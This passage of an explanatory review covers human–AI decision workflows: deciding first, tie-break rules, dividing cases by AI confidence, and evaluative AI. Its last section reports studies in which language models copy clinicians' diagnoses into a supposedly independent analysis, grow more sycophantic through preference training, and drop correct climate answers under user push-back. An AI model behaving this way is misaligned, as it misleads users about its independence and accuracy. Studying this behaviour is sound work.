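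Deciding first keeps the person from copying the AI's answer, but the two can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when people ignore the overlap between their own information and the AI's. With little overlap, even a weak AI helps. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse because they count the shared evidence twice, and only a stronger AI adds enough new information to make up for it. With a lot of overlap, people should work alone until the AI is good enough to replace them. An AI that performs well alone can therefore still be a poor advisor to someone who already has most of the same information.

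### Letting a rule combine the answers

If people struggle to weigh an AI's answer against their own, they can record a first judgment and let a formula combine it with the AI's. Researchers can fit the formula to past cases with known answers, so that its weights reflect how accurate the person and the AI each are and how much their information overlaps.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated how well this could work for the chest X-rays, using estimates radiologists had made with the clinical history but without the AI. They scored each method by how reliably it ranked patients with an abnormality above patients without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AI alone scored 0.85. Combining its predictions with the radiologists' estimates scored 0.88, which was better than 86 percent of the radiologists. This is only a small improvement over the AI alone, but radiologists who saw the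 AI's predictions and combined them with their own judgment gained no accuracy on average.

A formula like this needs probabilities. If the person and the AI each say only "yes" or "no", their disagreements have to be settled another way. *Beyond AI advice* describes a method called a hybrid confirmation tree. The person and the AI answer separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. One advantage is that every final answer is one that at least one person reached independently, which matters where the law or the public expects a human to be responsible.

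The researchers simulated the tie-break rule with more than 41,000 recorded decisions from ten datasets, covering skin cancer, colonoscopies, deepfake videos, news headlines, fake hotel reviews and several other subjects. They compared its accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice and made the final decision themselves. The rule was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with an overall estimate of 4.45 points.

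The advantage came from how people handled disagreement. When the AI was right and contradicted them, people adopted its answer only 34 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time. At those rates, in the 100 cases in the table above, a person with advice would keep the right answer in about 11 of the 14 cases that only they got right, but adopt it in only about 8 of the 24 that only the AI got right. With the 56 that both got right, the person would get 75 cases right, compared with 80 for the AI alone. If an equally skilled second person settled the 38 disagreements, about 27 of them would come out right, for a total of 83 correct cases.

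Real tie-breakers were less independent than that calculation assumes. They sided with the AI 71 percent of the time when it was right, but rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time when it was wrong. Cases that mislead an AI seem to mislead many people too. As a result, the rule was 10.4 points more accurate than people with advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. By the same break-even reasoning as before, the rule is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time, as it was in these datasets (77 percent). But the rule is the wrong choice where the AI's errors are rare and very harmful, because it leaves more of those errors uncorrected.

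The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the rule uses more human labor. It required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while the people with advice worked alone. The comparison is also only partly with deciding first. People answered and then revised after seeing the AI's prediction in only three of the ten datasets. In the others, they saw the advice while forming their answer or returned to the case in a later round.

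The rule's accuracy depends heavily on who breaks the ties. An analysis of the datasets where the same people judged cases with and without AI sorted people by their accuracy without it. When one of the most accurate people broke the ties, accuracy on the least accurate people's cases was 17 points higher than when those people had AI advice. When one of the least accurate people broke the ties, the rule did slightly worse than AI advice, no matter who had judged the case first. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors judge every case and have senior doctors decide only the disagreements.

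The rule also fails when people know almost nothing about the question. Some of the datasets included versions in which the AI explained its answers, and the rule did worse than this explained advice in 3 of 16 comparisons. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, which people without AI did correctly only 51 percent of the time, so having a person break ties was little better than chance.

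People may also change what they report once they know how the rule works. For example, a doctor who is 80 percent sure that a patient is ill may enter 100 to make sure the patient gets treated, if she expects the formula to average her answer with a low one from the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky left such systems out of their designs partly for this reason. The calculations for the chest X-rays and the ten datasets use answers from people who had no reason to exaggerate.

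### Dividing the cases

Another option is to let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and give the rest to people. The fact-checking experiment tested this directly. GPT-4o's assessments were calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the statements it rated 90 percent likely to be true really were true. The results were:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's assessment of every statement | 72.3% |
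| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decided confident cases, people decided the rest without its help | 74.7% |
| AI decided confident cases, people decided the rest with its help | 74.9% |

In the last arrangement, the AI decided any statement it rated below 33 percent or above 69 percent likely to be true. People would have lowered accuracy on those statements by overruling the AI too often. They were useful when the AI was uncertain, and were right about 62 percent of the time on statements it rated 50 percent likely to be true.

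Once the cases had been divided, showing people the AI's assessment made almost no difference, because an assessment is little help when the AI is unsure. A formula that combined people's estimates with the AI's got 75.3 percent of the statements right, about the same as dividing the cases, but it required a person to assess every statement.

The chest X-ray data support the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. If a missed diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51 percent of cases, and in most of those they should work without the AI. Seeing the AI's predictions didn't save them time either. If radiologists combined the information perfectly, the best assignment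 would have them work with the AI far more often.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued more broadly for separating the roles of humans and AI. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they propose that hospitals divide either the cases or the steps within each case. In their "doctor-first" model, for example, the radiologist makes the diagnosis, then the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up. This resembles deciding first, but the AI offers no second opinion for the radiologist to overrule.

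A hospital that wants a person to make every decision could still use the AI's confidence to choose whether that person judges a case before or after seeing the AI's advice. If the break-even point is 67 percent, deciding first makes sense when a calibrated AI's confidence is 60 percent, and seeing the advice first makes sense when it is 95 percent. This assumes that L and G are the same for easy and hard cases, which may not be true.

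People may also draw conclusions from the absence of an AI prediction. Many calculations of this kind use answers that people gave without AI, and assume that they would answer the same way if the AI withheld its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) questions that assumption by examining what clinicians do when they know that the AI has withheld a prediction that might be wrong. Withholding these predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall, but clinicians missed more of the conditions they were looking for. A doctor who is used to seeing warnings might take the absence of one as a sign that the patient doesn't have the condition.

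The division of cases will also shift as AI improves. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but far fewer, and would be hardly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. Amin and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, the AI alone will eventually do best, however much people's information overlaps with the AI's.

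### What only the person knows

The main objection to dividing cases by the AI's confidence is that an AI can be confident because it is missing relevant information. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opaque patch on a chest X-ray, which could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if not. An AI that sees only the image can't take the cough into account. It may be right about most patients with such a patch and confidently wrong about a particular one, and under a rule that automates confident cases, no radiologist would see that patient's X-ray.

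The experiment supports part of this objection. Radiologists judged more accurately when they had the clinical history. Among X-rays that the AI rated about the same, they gave higher probabilities to patients who had the abnormality. So they knew something that the AI's prediction didn't capture.

But having extra information doesn't necessarily tell people when to overrule the AI. The clinical history didn't make the radiologists noticeably better at using the AI's predictions. In the ten datasets, people stuck to their answer 80 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, but also 66 percent of the time when it was right. Some of them surely had a good reason to overrule the AI, but most of the time they seem to have done it out of habit.

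A formula that combines both answers makes some use of what the person knows, because a radiologist who has read about the cough will enter a different probability. But the formula doesn't take her reasons into account. It gives her answer of 30 percent the same weight whether she based it on a decisive fact in the patient's notes or on a vague impression. A colleague who could ask her why would treat the two cases very differently.

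The gap in knowledge between radiologists and AI may also close. The AI in the X-ray experiment lacked patients' clinical histories because privacy rules and practical obstacles made them hard to collect for training. A radiologist's judgment would add less to a system that could use those histories. Until then, a hospital that divides its cases between AI and radiologists saves radiologists' time but loses whatever they would have noticed in the cases they no longer see. Collecting a first judgment on every case keeps that information, but a radiologist still has to read every X-ray.

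## How does an aid that argues for and against use the options a person holds?

A hypothesis-driven aid argues for and against the options a person gives it, so how much it can help depends on those options. With a single answer, it has one option to test. With a shortlist, it can compare options, and with probabilities, it can calculate how far the evidence should change those probabilities. But an aid that weighs only the person's own options can't help someone who never thought of the right one. Experiments with these aids have given mixed results, and none tested whether asking for the person's options first helps.

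### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) proposed such aids in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, calling them "evaluative AI". The paper introduces the idea with two imaginary friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but hardly ever offers an opinion. When Miller described the two at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. This suggests the idea appeals to people, though the names may have biased the audience against Bluster.

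Miller objects to aids that start with a recommendation because they take control away from the person and encourage fixation on one answer. These aids usually explain themselves by listing the evidence for the recommended option and against the others. A doctor who suspects a different disease learns why the aid rejected it, but not what evidence supports it. If she finds the recommendation unconvincing, the aid offers her little else.

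Plain cognitive forcing doesn't satisfy Miller either, because people still get the AI's recommendation and a one-sided explanation of it, whether they wait 30 seconds or record an answer first. A doctor who has written down one diagnosis gets no help in testing it unless the aid happens to recommend the same one.

This describes the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested, but not every workflow in which people decide first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 gave its own diagnoses and criticized each diagnosis the physicians had entered. Asking people to decide first can therefore provide the options that an aid then examines.

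The proposal builds on research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues into how experts make sense of puzzling situations. Experts use intuition to narrow the possibilities to a few, then look for evidence about each one in turn. Miller argues that an aid should supply evidence at that point instead of interrupting with an answer. The aid is meant for important decisions that people make rarely enough to spend time on. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers, and that people who ignore an AI's explanations may ignore its evidence too.

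In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The aid highlights three likely ones without ranking them: melanoma, basal cell carcinoma (a common, slow-growing skin cancer) and actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by sun damage). The doctor chooses basal cell carcinoma and sees the evidence for and against it. The lesion's color, position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. She can then review the evidence for the other conditions in the same way.

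The doctor's only input here is a click, which she makes after the aid has narrowed the list. Nothing records what she thought beforehand. Evaluative AI is therefore not automatically a decide-first workflow, although a designer could make it one by asking for the doctor's options before the aid highlights any.

### One lesion, three kinds of input

To produce evidence for and against an option, an aid needs a way to measure it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, use the weight of evidence, which compares how likely a finding is if an option is true with how likely it is if the option is false:

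weight of evidence = log (P(finding if the option is true) / P(finding if it is false))

A finding with a positive weight supports the option, one with a negative weight counts against it, and one with a weight of zero does neither. The option's total is the sum of the weights of all the findings.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that a lesion can be only one of three things, all equally likely before anyone examines it. It has three features, which occur independently of one another in each condition. These percentages are invented:

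| Share of cases with the feature | Basal cell carcinoma | Actinic keratosis | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sometimes bleeds | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Asymmetric shape | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Recent change of color | 20% | 20% | 70% |

The doctor hasn't thought of melanoma, but a lesion with all three features has an 85 percent chance of being melanoma, a 12 percent chance of being basal cell carcinoma and a 3 percent chance of being actinic keratosis.

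If she commits to one answer, basal cell carcinoma, the aid can compare it with everything else. Bleeding occurs in 60 percent of these cancers but in an average of 22.5 percent of cases of the other two conditions, which gives it a weight of 0.98 (using natural logarithms). The asymmetric shape has a weight of −0.92 and the change of color −0.81, for a total of −0.75. The aid can show her that two of the three features, and the evidence as a whole, count against her answer. But it has only tested her answer, so she doesn't learn what would fit better. The aid also has no information about her second choice, so it can't single that out to compare with her answer, which might be the comparison she most needs.

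If the doctor enters an unranked shortlist of basal cell carcinoma and actinic keratosis, the aid can compare the two directly. Bleeding is four times as common in basal cell carcinoma, so it favors that diagnosis. The other two features are equally common in both, so they don't help her choose. The aid could also suggest looking for another feature that is common in one condition and rare in the other. Comparing the diagnoses is more useful to a doctor torn between them than assessing either one alone.

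In this case, though, the comparison makes matters worse. If her two options were the only possibilities, basal cell carcinoma would be 80 percent likely, but its real probability is 12 percent. The shape and the change of color should worry her, but they don't affect the comparison because they fit both options equally badly.

Third, she might enter a ranked list with probabilities. Suppose that, from the patient's history alone, she puts basal cell carcinoma at 60 percent, actinic keratosis at 35 percent and "something else" at 5 percent. The aid can multiply each figure by the chance of seeing all three features in that condition (0.024, 0.006 and 0.168, respectively) and rescale the results to add up to 100 percent. Basal cell carcinoma falls slightly, to 58 percent, actinic keratosis falls to 8 percent, and "something else" rises to 34 percent. She can now see how far the evidence should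 change her estimates, and that "something else", which she had almost dismissed, deserves a closer look.

This works only if her probabilities don't already reflect the features. If she had examined the lesion before entering her probabilities, the aid would count the bleeding, shape and color twice, much as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did when they treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own. The aid therefore needs a record of what her probabilities are based on. It would also carry over any overconfidence in them.

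The layout of the form can also rule out a condition. If she has to divide 100 percent between the conditions she has listed, with no line for anything else, melanoma starts at zero and stays there, because multiplying zero by any amount of evidence gives zero.

### The answer nobody listed

An aid that weighs only the person's options can therefore leave them more confident in a wrong answer. The obvious remedy is to add other options after the person has recorded their own. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) describes a skin cancer prototype with areas labeled "Your Diagnosis" and "Other Diagnosis". The system suggests conditions in the second area, and the doctor drags those she wants to consider into the first. If she had to enter her own diagnoses before seeing the suggestions, she would keep the benefit of thinking alone and still see a diagnosis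 she had missed, such as melanoma.

But an added option is also a hint. If she lists two conditions and the aid adds only melanoma, she can easily guess what it has concluded, so it has in effect given her a recommendation. Adding several conditions in no particular order weakens the hint, but then she has to spend time ruling out unlikely ones.

One of Miller's suggestions is to show every option whose probability is close to the leading option's, perhaps without the probabilities. If the aid gives melanoma 85 percent and the next condition 12 percent, a strict version of this rule would show only melanoma, while a looser version would include conditions that are probably wrong. The rule produces a useful shortlist only when the aid gives several options similar probabilities.

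Another remedy is to make evidence available for every option, which is practical when there are only a few. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets a user upload an image of a skin lesion, select a hypothesis and see the evidence for and against it. *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, a tutorial for a similar interface, offers seven diagnoses and tells users that they don't need to view them all. Users must still give a likelihood for all seven at the end, including any they didn't open. This method wouldn't work for a general practitioner trying to explain a patient's tiredness, because there are too many possible causes to go through.

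Highlighting a few likely options at the start, as in Miller's example, saves time and can bring up a condition the doctor would have missed. But nobody then finds out which conditions she would have listed herself. She may also stop considering the four conditions the aid didn't highlight, and if one of those is correct, the aid will have caused her to miss it.

An aid could also warn the doctor without naming another condition. In the example, the shape and the change of color are both uncommon in the two conditions she listed. The aid could point out that neither explains these features well and leave her to think of one that does. She would still do the reasoning herself, but the warning won't help if she has never heard of the disease.

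None of these remedies works when the right answer is outside the categories the aid can recognize. For example, a system trained on seven skin conditions can't suggest any other condition.

Some designers of medical software faced similar choices in the early 1980s, when they built critiquing systems, which commented on a physician's plan. One was ATTENDING, by Perry Miller (not the Tim Miller who proposed evaluative AI). An anesthesiologist described the patient, the operation and the planned anesthetic, and the program wrote a critique of the plan's risks and of reasonable alternatives. Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments, after physicians complained about having to override its suggestions. In their version, the physician entered a treatment plan, and the program compared it with its own and explained the important differences.

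Both programs could bring up something the physician had left out, because they drew on more than the physician's plan. ONCOCIN worked out its own full recommendation, which evaluative AI is supposed to avoid. But it commented only where the physician's plan differed in a way that mattered, so a physician with a sound plan would see little of that recommendation. To get these comments, the physician had to enter a complete plan, which is far more work than clicking on a diagnosis.

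These programs worked from explicit medical rules. If the aid is a language model, sycophancy is a further risk, which *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studies.

### What happened when people used these aids

Le and colleagues asked 302 people online to judge whether 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges to show how likely they thought each was. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence about it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

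| | Prediction with its evidence | The same evidence, prediction hidden | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the AI when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |

People who saw the evidence on all three prices had the best scores and took no longer than the others. Compared with people who saw the prediction, they agreed with the AI's mistakes much less often and rejected its correct answers a little more often. Hiding the prediction without showing evidence on the other prices reduced overreliance just as much, but people then rejected far more correct answers and often couldn't tell which price the evidence was about.

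The improvement in the error score was statistically significant but small. The score is the same squared error that Green and Chen subtracted from 1. Someone who was always 50 percent confident would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average in any group.

The benefit also depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose everyone who stopped agreeing with a wrong prediction chose the right price instead. By the break-even formula, the AI would then have to be right less than about 76 percent of the time for showing evidence on all three prices to lead to more correct answers than showing the prediction. The threshold would be lower still, because some of those people must have moved to the other wrong price.

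Le and colleagues gave the same task to another 95 people and asked them to explain each choice, to learn how they weighed the options. Those with evidence on all three prices referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did. One of them ruled out a high price, found low and medium hard to separate, and chose medium because the house's age counted strongly against low. When two prices had similar support, people recognized that the evidence was inconclusive and often relied on what they knew about houses. But for one house with a high price, all the evidence pointed to medium and everyone chose medium, so misleading evidence can apparently be as persuasive as a wrong recommendation.

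These explanations show which prices people compared, but not which one they had favored before seeing any evidence.

In a second, less encouraging test, Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. The average error scores were 0.200 for people with no AI, 0.173 for those who saw only a recommendation, 0.185 for those who saw the evidence at once, and 0.230 for those who could open it with a button. These differences could be due to chance, especially as each person judged only four cases, but they give no sign that evidence on request helped.

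Only 57 of the 91 people who could open the evidence did so in every round. When describing how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 of the characteristics in the profiles, such as age or education, compared with 3.1 among people with no AI. The evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking, which evaluative AI is meant to prevent. However, evaluative AI had little chance to help in this task because there were only two possible answers. Evidence against one was evidence for the other, so people had no range of hypotheses to explore.

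In *A Hypothesis-Driven Approach to Explainable Goal Recognition* (Alshehri, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2025), 275 people judged which of three ports a ship was heading for and whether to send the Coast Guard. The AI was right half the time. Some people saw its prediction, some also saw the probability of each port, and others saw only the strongest evidence for and against each port.

In the two simple scenarios, people who saw only the evidence predicted the ship's destination less accurately than people who saw the plain prediction. They were more accurate in three of the four harder scenarios, but they beat the people who saw probabilities in only one. They also accepted fewer wrong predictions about the destination and missed more correct ones. Results for the Coast Guard decision were mixed. The method assumes that the real destination is among the candidates, so the experiment couldn't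 show what happens when it isn't.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people require before they say yes. In their experiment, 290 people in the United Kingdom judged whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers measured each person's threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

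c = −½ (Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate))

The hit rate is the share of real themes a person accepts, and the false alarm rate is the share of false ones they accept. Z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve. A person who accepts 60 percent of real themes and 20 percent of false ones has a threshold of about 0.3. Someone who accepts 70 and 28 percent is equally good at telling real themes from false ones but says yes more readily, so their threshold is near 0.

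Accuracy was about the same in every group. People who saw a recommendation had thresholds 0.19 to 0.34 lower than people who had no AI. One of these groups could also explore alternative interpretations, and its thresholds were still 0.21 lower, so letting people examine other options doesn't seem to cancel the effect of a recommendation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had thresholds only 0.09 lower than people who had no AI, which could be due to chance. They were also the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

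At baseline, people were very reluctant to accept a theme, with a threshold of 1.16, far above the neutral value of 0. A recommendation made them somewhat less reluctant. Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias, but whether it is a bias or a correction depends on how often the themes are real and how serious each kind of mistake is. The difference between 0.09 and 0.19 is not much larger than the uncertainty in either figure.

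None of these four experiments isolates the effect of asking people for their hypothesis first. They varied whether people saw a recommendation and which evidence they saw, but nobody had to record their options before the evidence became available. Kornowicz points out that the interface in the house-price study displayed the evidence for a low price by default, so some people may have started from an option they hadn't chosen. A proper test would give two groups the same aid and have only one of them list their options beforehand. Everett and colleagues' trial comes closest. It found no clear difference in overall scores, but its GPT-4 system also proposed its own diagnoses.

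### Reading the evidence with an answer in mind

Asking for a hypothesis first could also backfire. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that people who have to make a prediction before seeing an AI's output are anchored to that prediction and must fit the output to it, which invites biased reasoning. Their argument is about aids that give a recommendation, but people could interpret evidence with the same bias. A doctor who has entered "basal cell carcinoma" may take the bleeding as confirmation and dismiss the asymmetric shape as a quirk of this lesion. If she chooses which evidence to open, she may not look at the evidence against her answer.

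Kornowicz's participants mostly opened the evidence on both sides within a few seconds, which is some reassurance on the last point. But they hadn't committed to an answer and had no professional pride at stake.

Miller cites a 2003 study suggesting that early commitment isn't always harmful. Anesthesiology residents who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Residents who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. They may simply have been better doctors, so the study doesn't show that getting others to commit early would improve their decisions. It does suggest that what people do after committing matters more than whether they commit early.

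A shortlist might reduce the problem, since someone who has named two options has admitted that the first could be wrong. It did not help in the lesion example, where both of the doctor's options were wrong and comparing them only strengthened her belief in one.

Holmberg and colleagues also object that evaluative AI generates its evidence separately from the person's own analysis, so the person has no part in making the arguments. The prototype with the two diagnosis areas partly addresses this objection. The doctor can correct the features the AI detects, which changes its suggestions, and she can remove a piece of evidence or move it from one side to the other. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, also want people to be able to contest what the aid presents, and propose building it on computational argumentation, a formal way of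 representing how claims support and attack one another.

A doctor who notices that the AI has mistaken a hair for part of the lesion can correct this by editing the evidence. But a doctor who is set on basal cell carcinoma can also delete the asymmetric shape from the evidence.

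## Does telling the AI what you think bias its answer?

A language model that reads a person's answer before giving its own tends to move toward that answer, even when told to work independently. This can make the model's answer better or worse, depending on whether the person is right, but either way its agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Software can avoid the problem by getting the model's analysis before showing it the person's view. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, but mostly in simulations without real users.

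### People anchor their advisors too

A manager who doesn't know how long a project will take can ask a colleague, or she can ask and add, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?" The added question gives the colleague an anchor. The example comes from OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published Reif and colleagues' research on how people seek advice.

In laboratory and everyday samples, people who wanted advice about a number included an anchor like this 20 to 50 percent of the time. Reif and colleagues looked for the reasons in five preregistered studies with 6,981 people. People were more likely to include an anchor if they wanted to seem capable and hard-working, and less likely if they were trying not to influence the advisor. Including one improved the advisor's impression of the person asking but made the final decision less accurate.

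People have less reason to impress a piece of software, but they also reveal their opinions for other reasons. *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found, in two further studies with 2,109 people, that those who had engaged more deeply with a decision before asking for advice were more likely to anchor their advisor by including their own view. The researchers' explanation is that thinking about a question brings one's own view to mind, so it slips into the request.

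Deciding first protects a person's judgment from the advisor's influence, but it also makes the person more likely to influence the advisor. A workflow that then passes the recorded answer to a language model anchors the model every time.

### An "independent" analysis

In Everett and colleagues' trial, the physicians who decided first pasted their answers into the GPT-4 system along with the case. The system's standing instructions told the model to conduct its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input" (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025, *From Tool to Teammate*, preprint).

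The person running the sessions noticed signs in the transcripts that the model wasn't doing this. The researchers then took a random sample of 58 cases, 29 from each group, and compared the AI's supposedly independent lists with the first answers of decide-first physicians on the same cases. This is how often the AI's list contained everything the physician had listed:

| | AI had not seen the physician's answers | AI had seen them |
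|---|---|---|
| All of the physician's initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| All of the physician's next steps | 24% | 52% |

The analysis was exploratory, since the researchers thought of it only after seeing the transcripts, and the sample was small. For the diagnoses, the percentages represent 1 case versus 14, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. For the next steps, they represent 7 versus 15, which could more easily be due to chance. The overlap also doesn't show that the AI's advice got worse, because many of the physicians' ideas were probably good.

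Telling the model to analyze the case first was unlikely to make its analysis independent of the physician's diagnoses. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and everything in its input can affect every piece. The instruction changed where the analysis appeared in the answer, but the diagnoses were already in the input when the model began writing.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, by several of the same researchers, repeated the comparison on a larger scale. They ran 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through 21 configurations of eight models, 20 times each. The models received each case alone and then with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, which they were told not to mimic. The share of runs in which the AI named at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 65.8 to 93.5 percent, and the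 share for next steps rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. When the researchers showed GPT-4o the answers that physicians had given in the earlier trial, the share for diagnoses rose from 8.3 to 79.4 percent.

The effect on accuracy depended on whether the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis. When it did, the AI's list was an average of 20.4 percentage points more likely to include that diagnosis, though some of that gain must be copying. When the researchers removed the correct diagnosis from the clinician's list, the AI became an average of 5.4 points less likely to find it. This drop varied greatly between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro lost almost none.

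The researchers distinguish this copying from ordinary sycophancy. A doctor can see when a chatbot is agreeing with her and discount its agreement, but if her own diagnosis appears third in a list headed "independent analysis", she can't tell whether the AI found it or copied it.

### What an echo costs

In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, where the person was right in 70 and an independent AI in 80, agreement justified 90 percent confidence. If the AI instead repeats the person's answer in a random half of the cases and judges the rest independently, the two agree in 81 cases and are right in 63 of them, so agreement justifies only 78 percent confidence. The AI also offers the right answer in only 12 of the 30 cases the person gets wrong, down from 24. The person can't tell when the AI has just repeated their answer, so they will probably feel about as reassured as before. *SWAY*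 (2026) cites research in which agreeable models made users more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

It can be reasonable for an AI to take a competent doctor's opinion into account, since she may know things that the written case leaves out. This explains part of the benefit of good clinicians' lists. An answer that has moved toward her view could be a sensible joint answer, but it isn't a second opinion, and if she then averages it with her own, her view counts twice.

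Models also seem to give users' views too much weight. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research that found models moved further toward users' beliefs than an ideal reasoner would. It also describes a 2025 experiment in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong answers 63.7 percent of the time on average.

### How training rewards agreement

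Everett and colleagues connect the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. People compare possible responses and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a scoring model that predicts what people will like, then adjust the chatbot so its responses score higher. If the people doing the comparing sometimes prefer a response that agrees with them to one that corrects them, the chatbot learns to agree, even if nobody intends it to.

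Fortune (2026) reports that a study in *Science* found sycophancy in all 11 AI systems it tested, and that people trusted and preferred AI more when it justified their convictions. A company that trains its model on users' approval, or wants them to come back, therefore has a reason to leave some sycophancy in place.

More direct evidence comes from *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026), which tested four series of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. In every series, the later stages made the model more likely to agree with a preference the user had stated. In the clearest case, OLMo 3.1 32B, stating a preference raised agreement by 19 percentage points before a stage of training on preferred and rejected responses, and by 42 points after it.

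### How agreeable are current models?

In the main experiment, Parikh asked 106 models, including several released in 2026, yes-or-no questions about 20 personal decisions, such as what to call a cat. Saying "I've settled on Willow" before asking whether it was the better name raised agreement by an average of 24 points compared with a neutral question. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models. A person who has just recorded a first judgment is in much the same position as someone who has settled on a name.

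Some of the newer models agreed less often when the user sought agreement in one particular way. When the user wrote "Willow is the better choice, right?", Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less often than with the neutral question. But it agreed 14 points more often when "right?" became "maybe?". Parikh concludes that models are reacting to the form of the request and haven't learned to discount users' preferences in general. The test was limited to one-word answers and to decisions that were matters of taste or had two defensible options, so agreeing was never a factual mistake.

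Researchers from UNESCO and University College London took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and challenged the answers, first with simple disagreement, then by claiming expertise and finally with made-up evidence. According to allAfrica (2026), every model changed some of its answers. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement. Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points overall under sustained pressure.

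The average may hide large differences between models. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, notes that the UNESCO report gives no results by model for this test, and describes a small test of the same kind with three popular chatbots. In 27 conversations about false climate claims, none of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept calling the claims false throughout, but the free version of ChatGPT stopped doing so in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot is a small sample, but the results suggest that the choice of model matters.

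Sycophancy may be less common in ordinary use than in these tests, because most users don't set out to provoke it. Willison (2026) quotes an analysis in which Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 9 percent of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure was 25 percent for conversations about relationships and 38 percent for those about spirituality.

A model that never changes its answer would be no better as an advisor. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, the researchers also argued with models that had already chosen a diagnosis. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-5 was much good at distinguishing correct arguments from wrong ones. GPT-4o switched to the correct diagnosis every time a clinician argued for it, but it also gave up a correct diagnosis for a plausible wrong one 97 percent of the time. GPT-5 in reasoning mode gave up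 a correct diagnosis only 6 to 7 percent of the time, but when it was wrong, it accepted the correct diagnosis in only about 27 percent of cases.

### Storing the AI's analysis first

A hypothesis-driven aid has to know a doctor's options to argue for and against them, but a second opinion is most useful when those options haven't influenced it. These requirements conflict only if one model has to do both jobs from the same input. A model can give a second opinion from the case alone, and it can give evidence for and against each option without knowing which one the doctor favors. Only comparing the doctor's opinion with the second opinion requires all the information, including the doctor's preference, and that can be done last.

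The most complete separation works like this:

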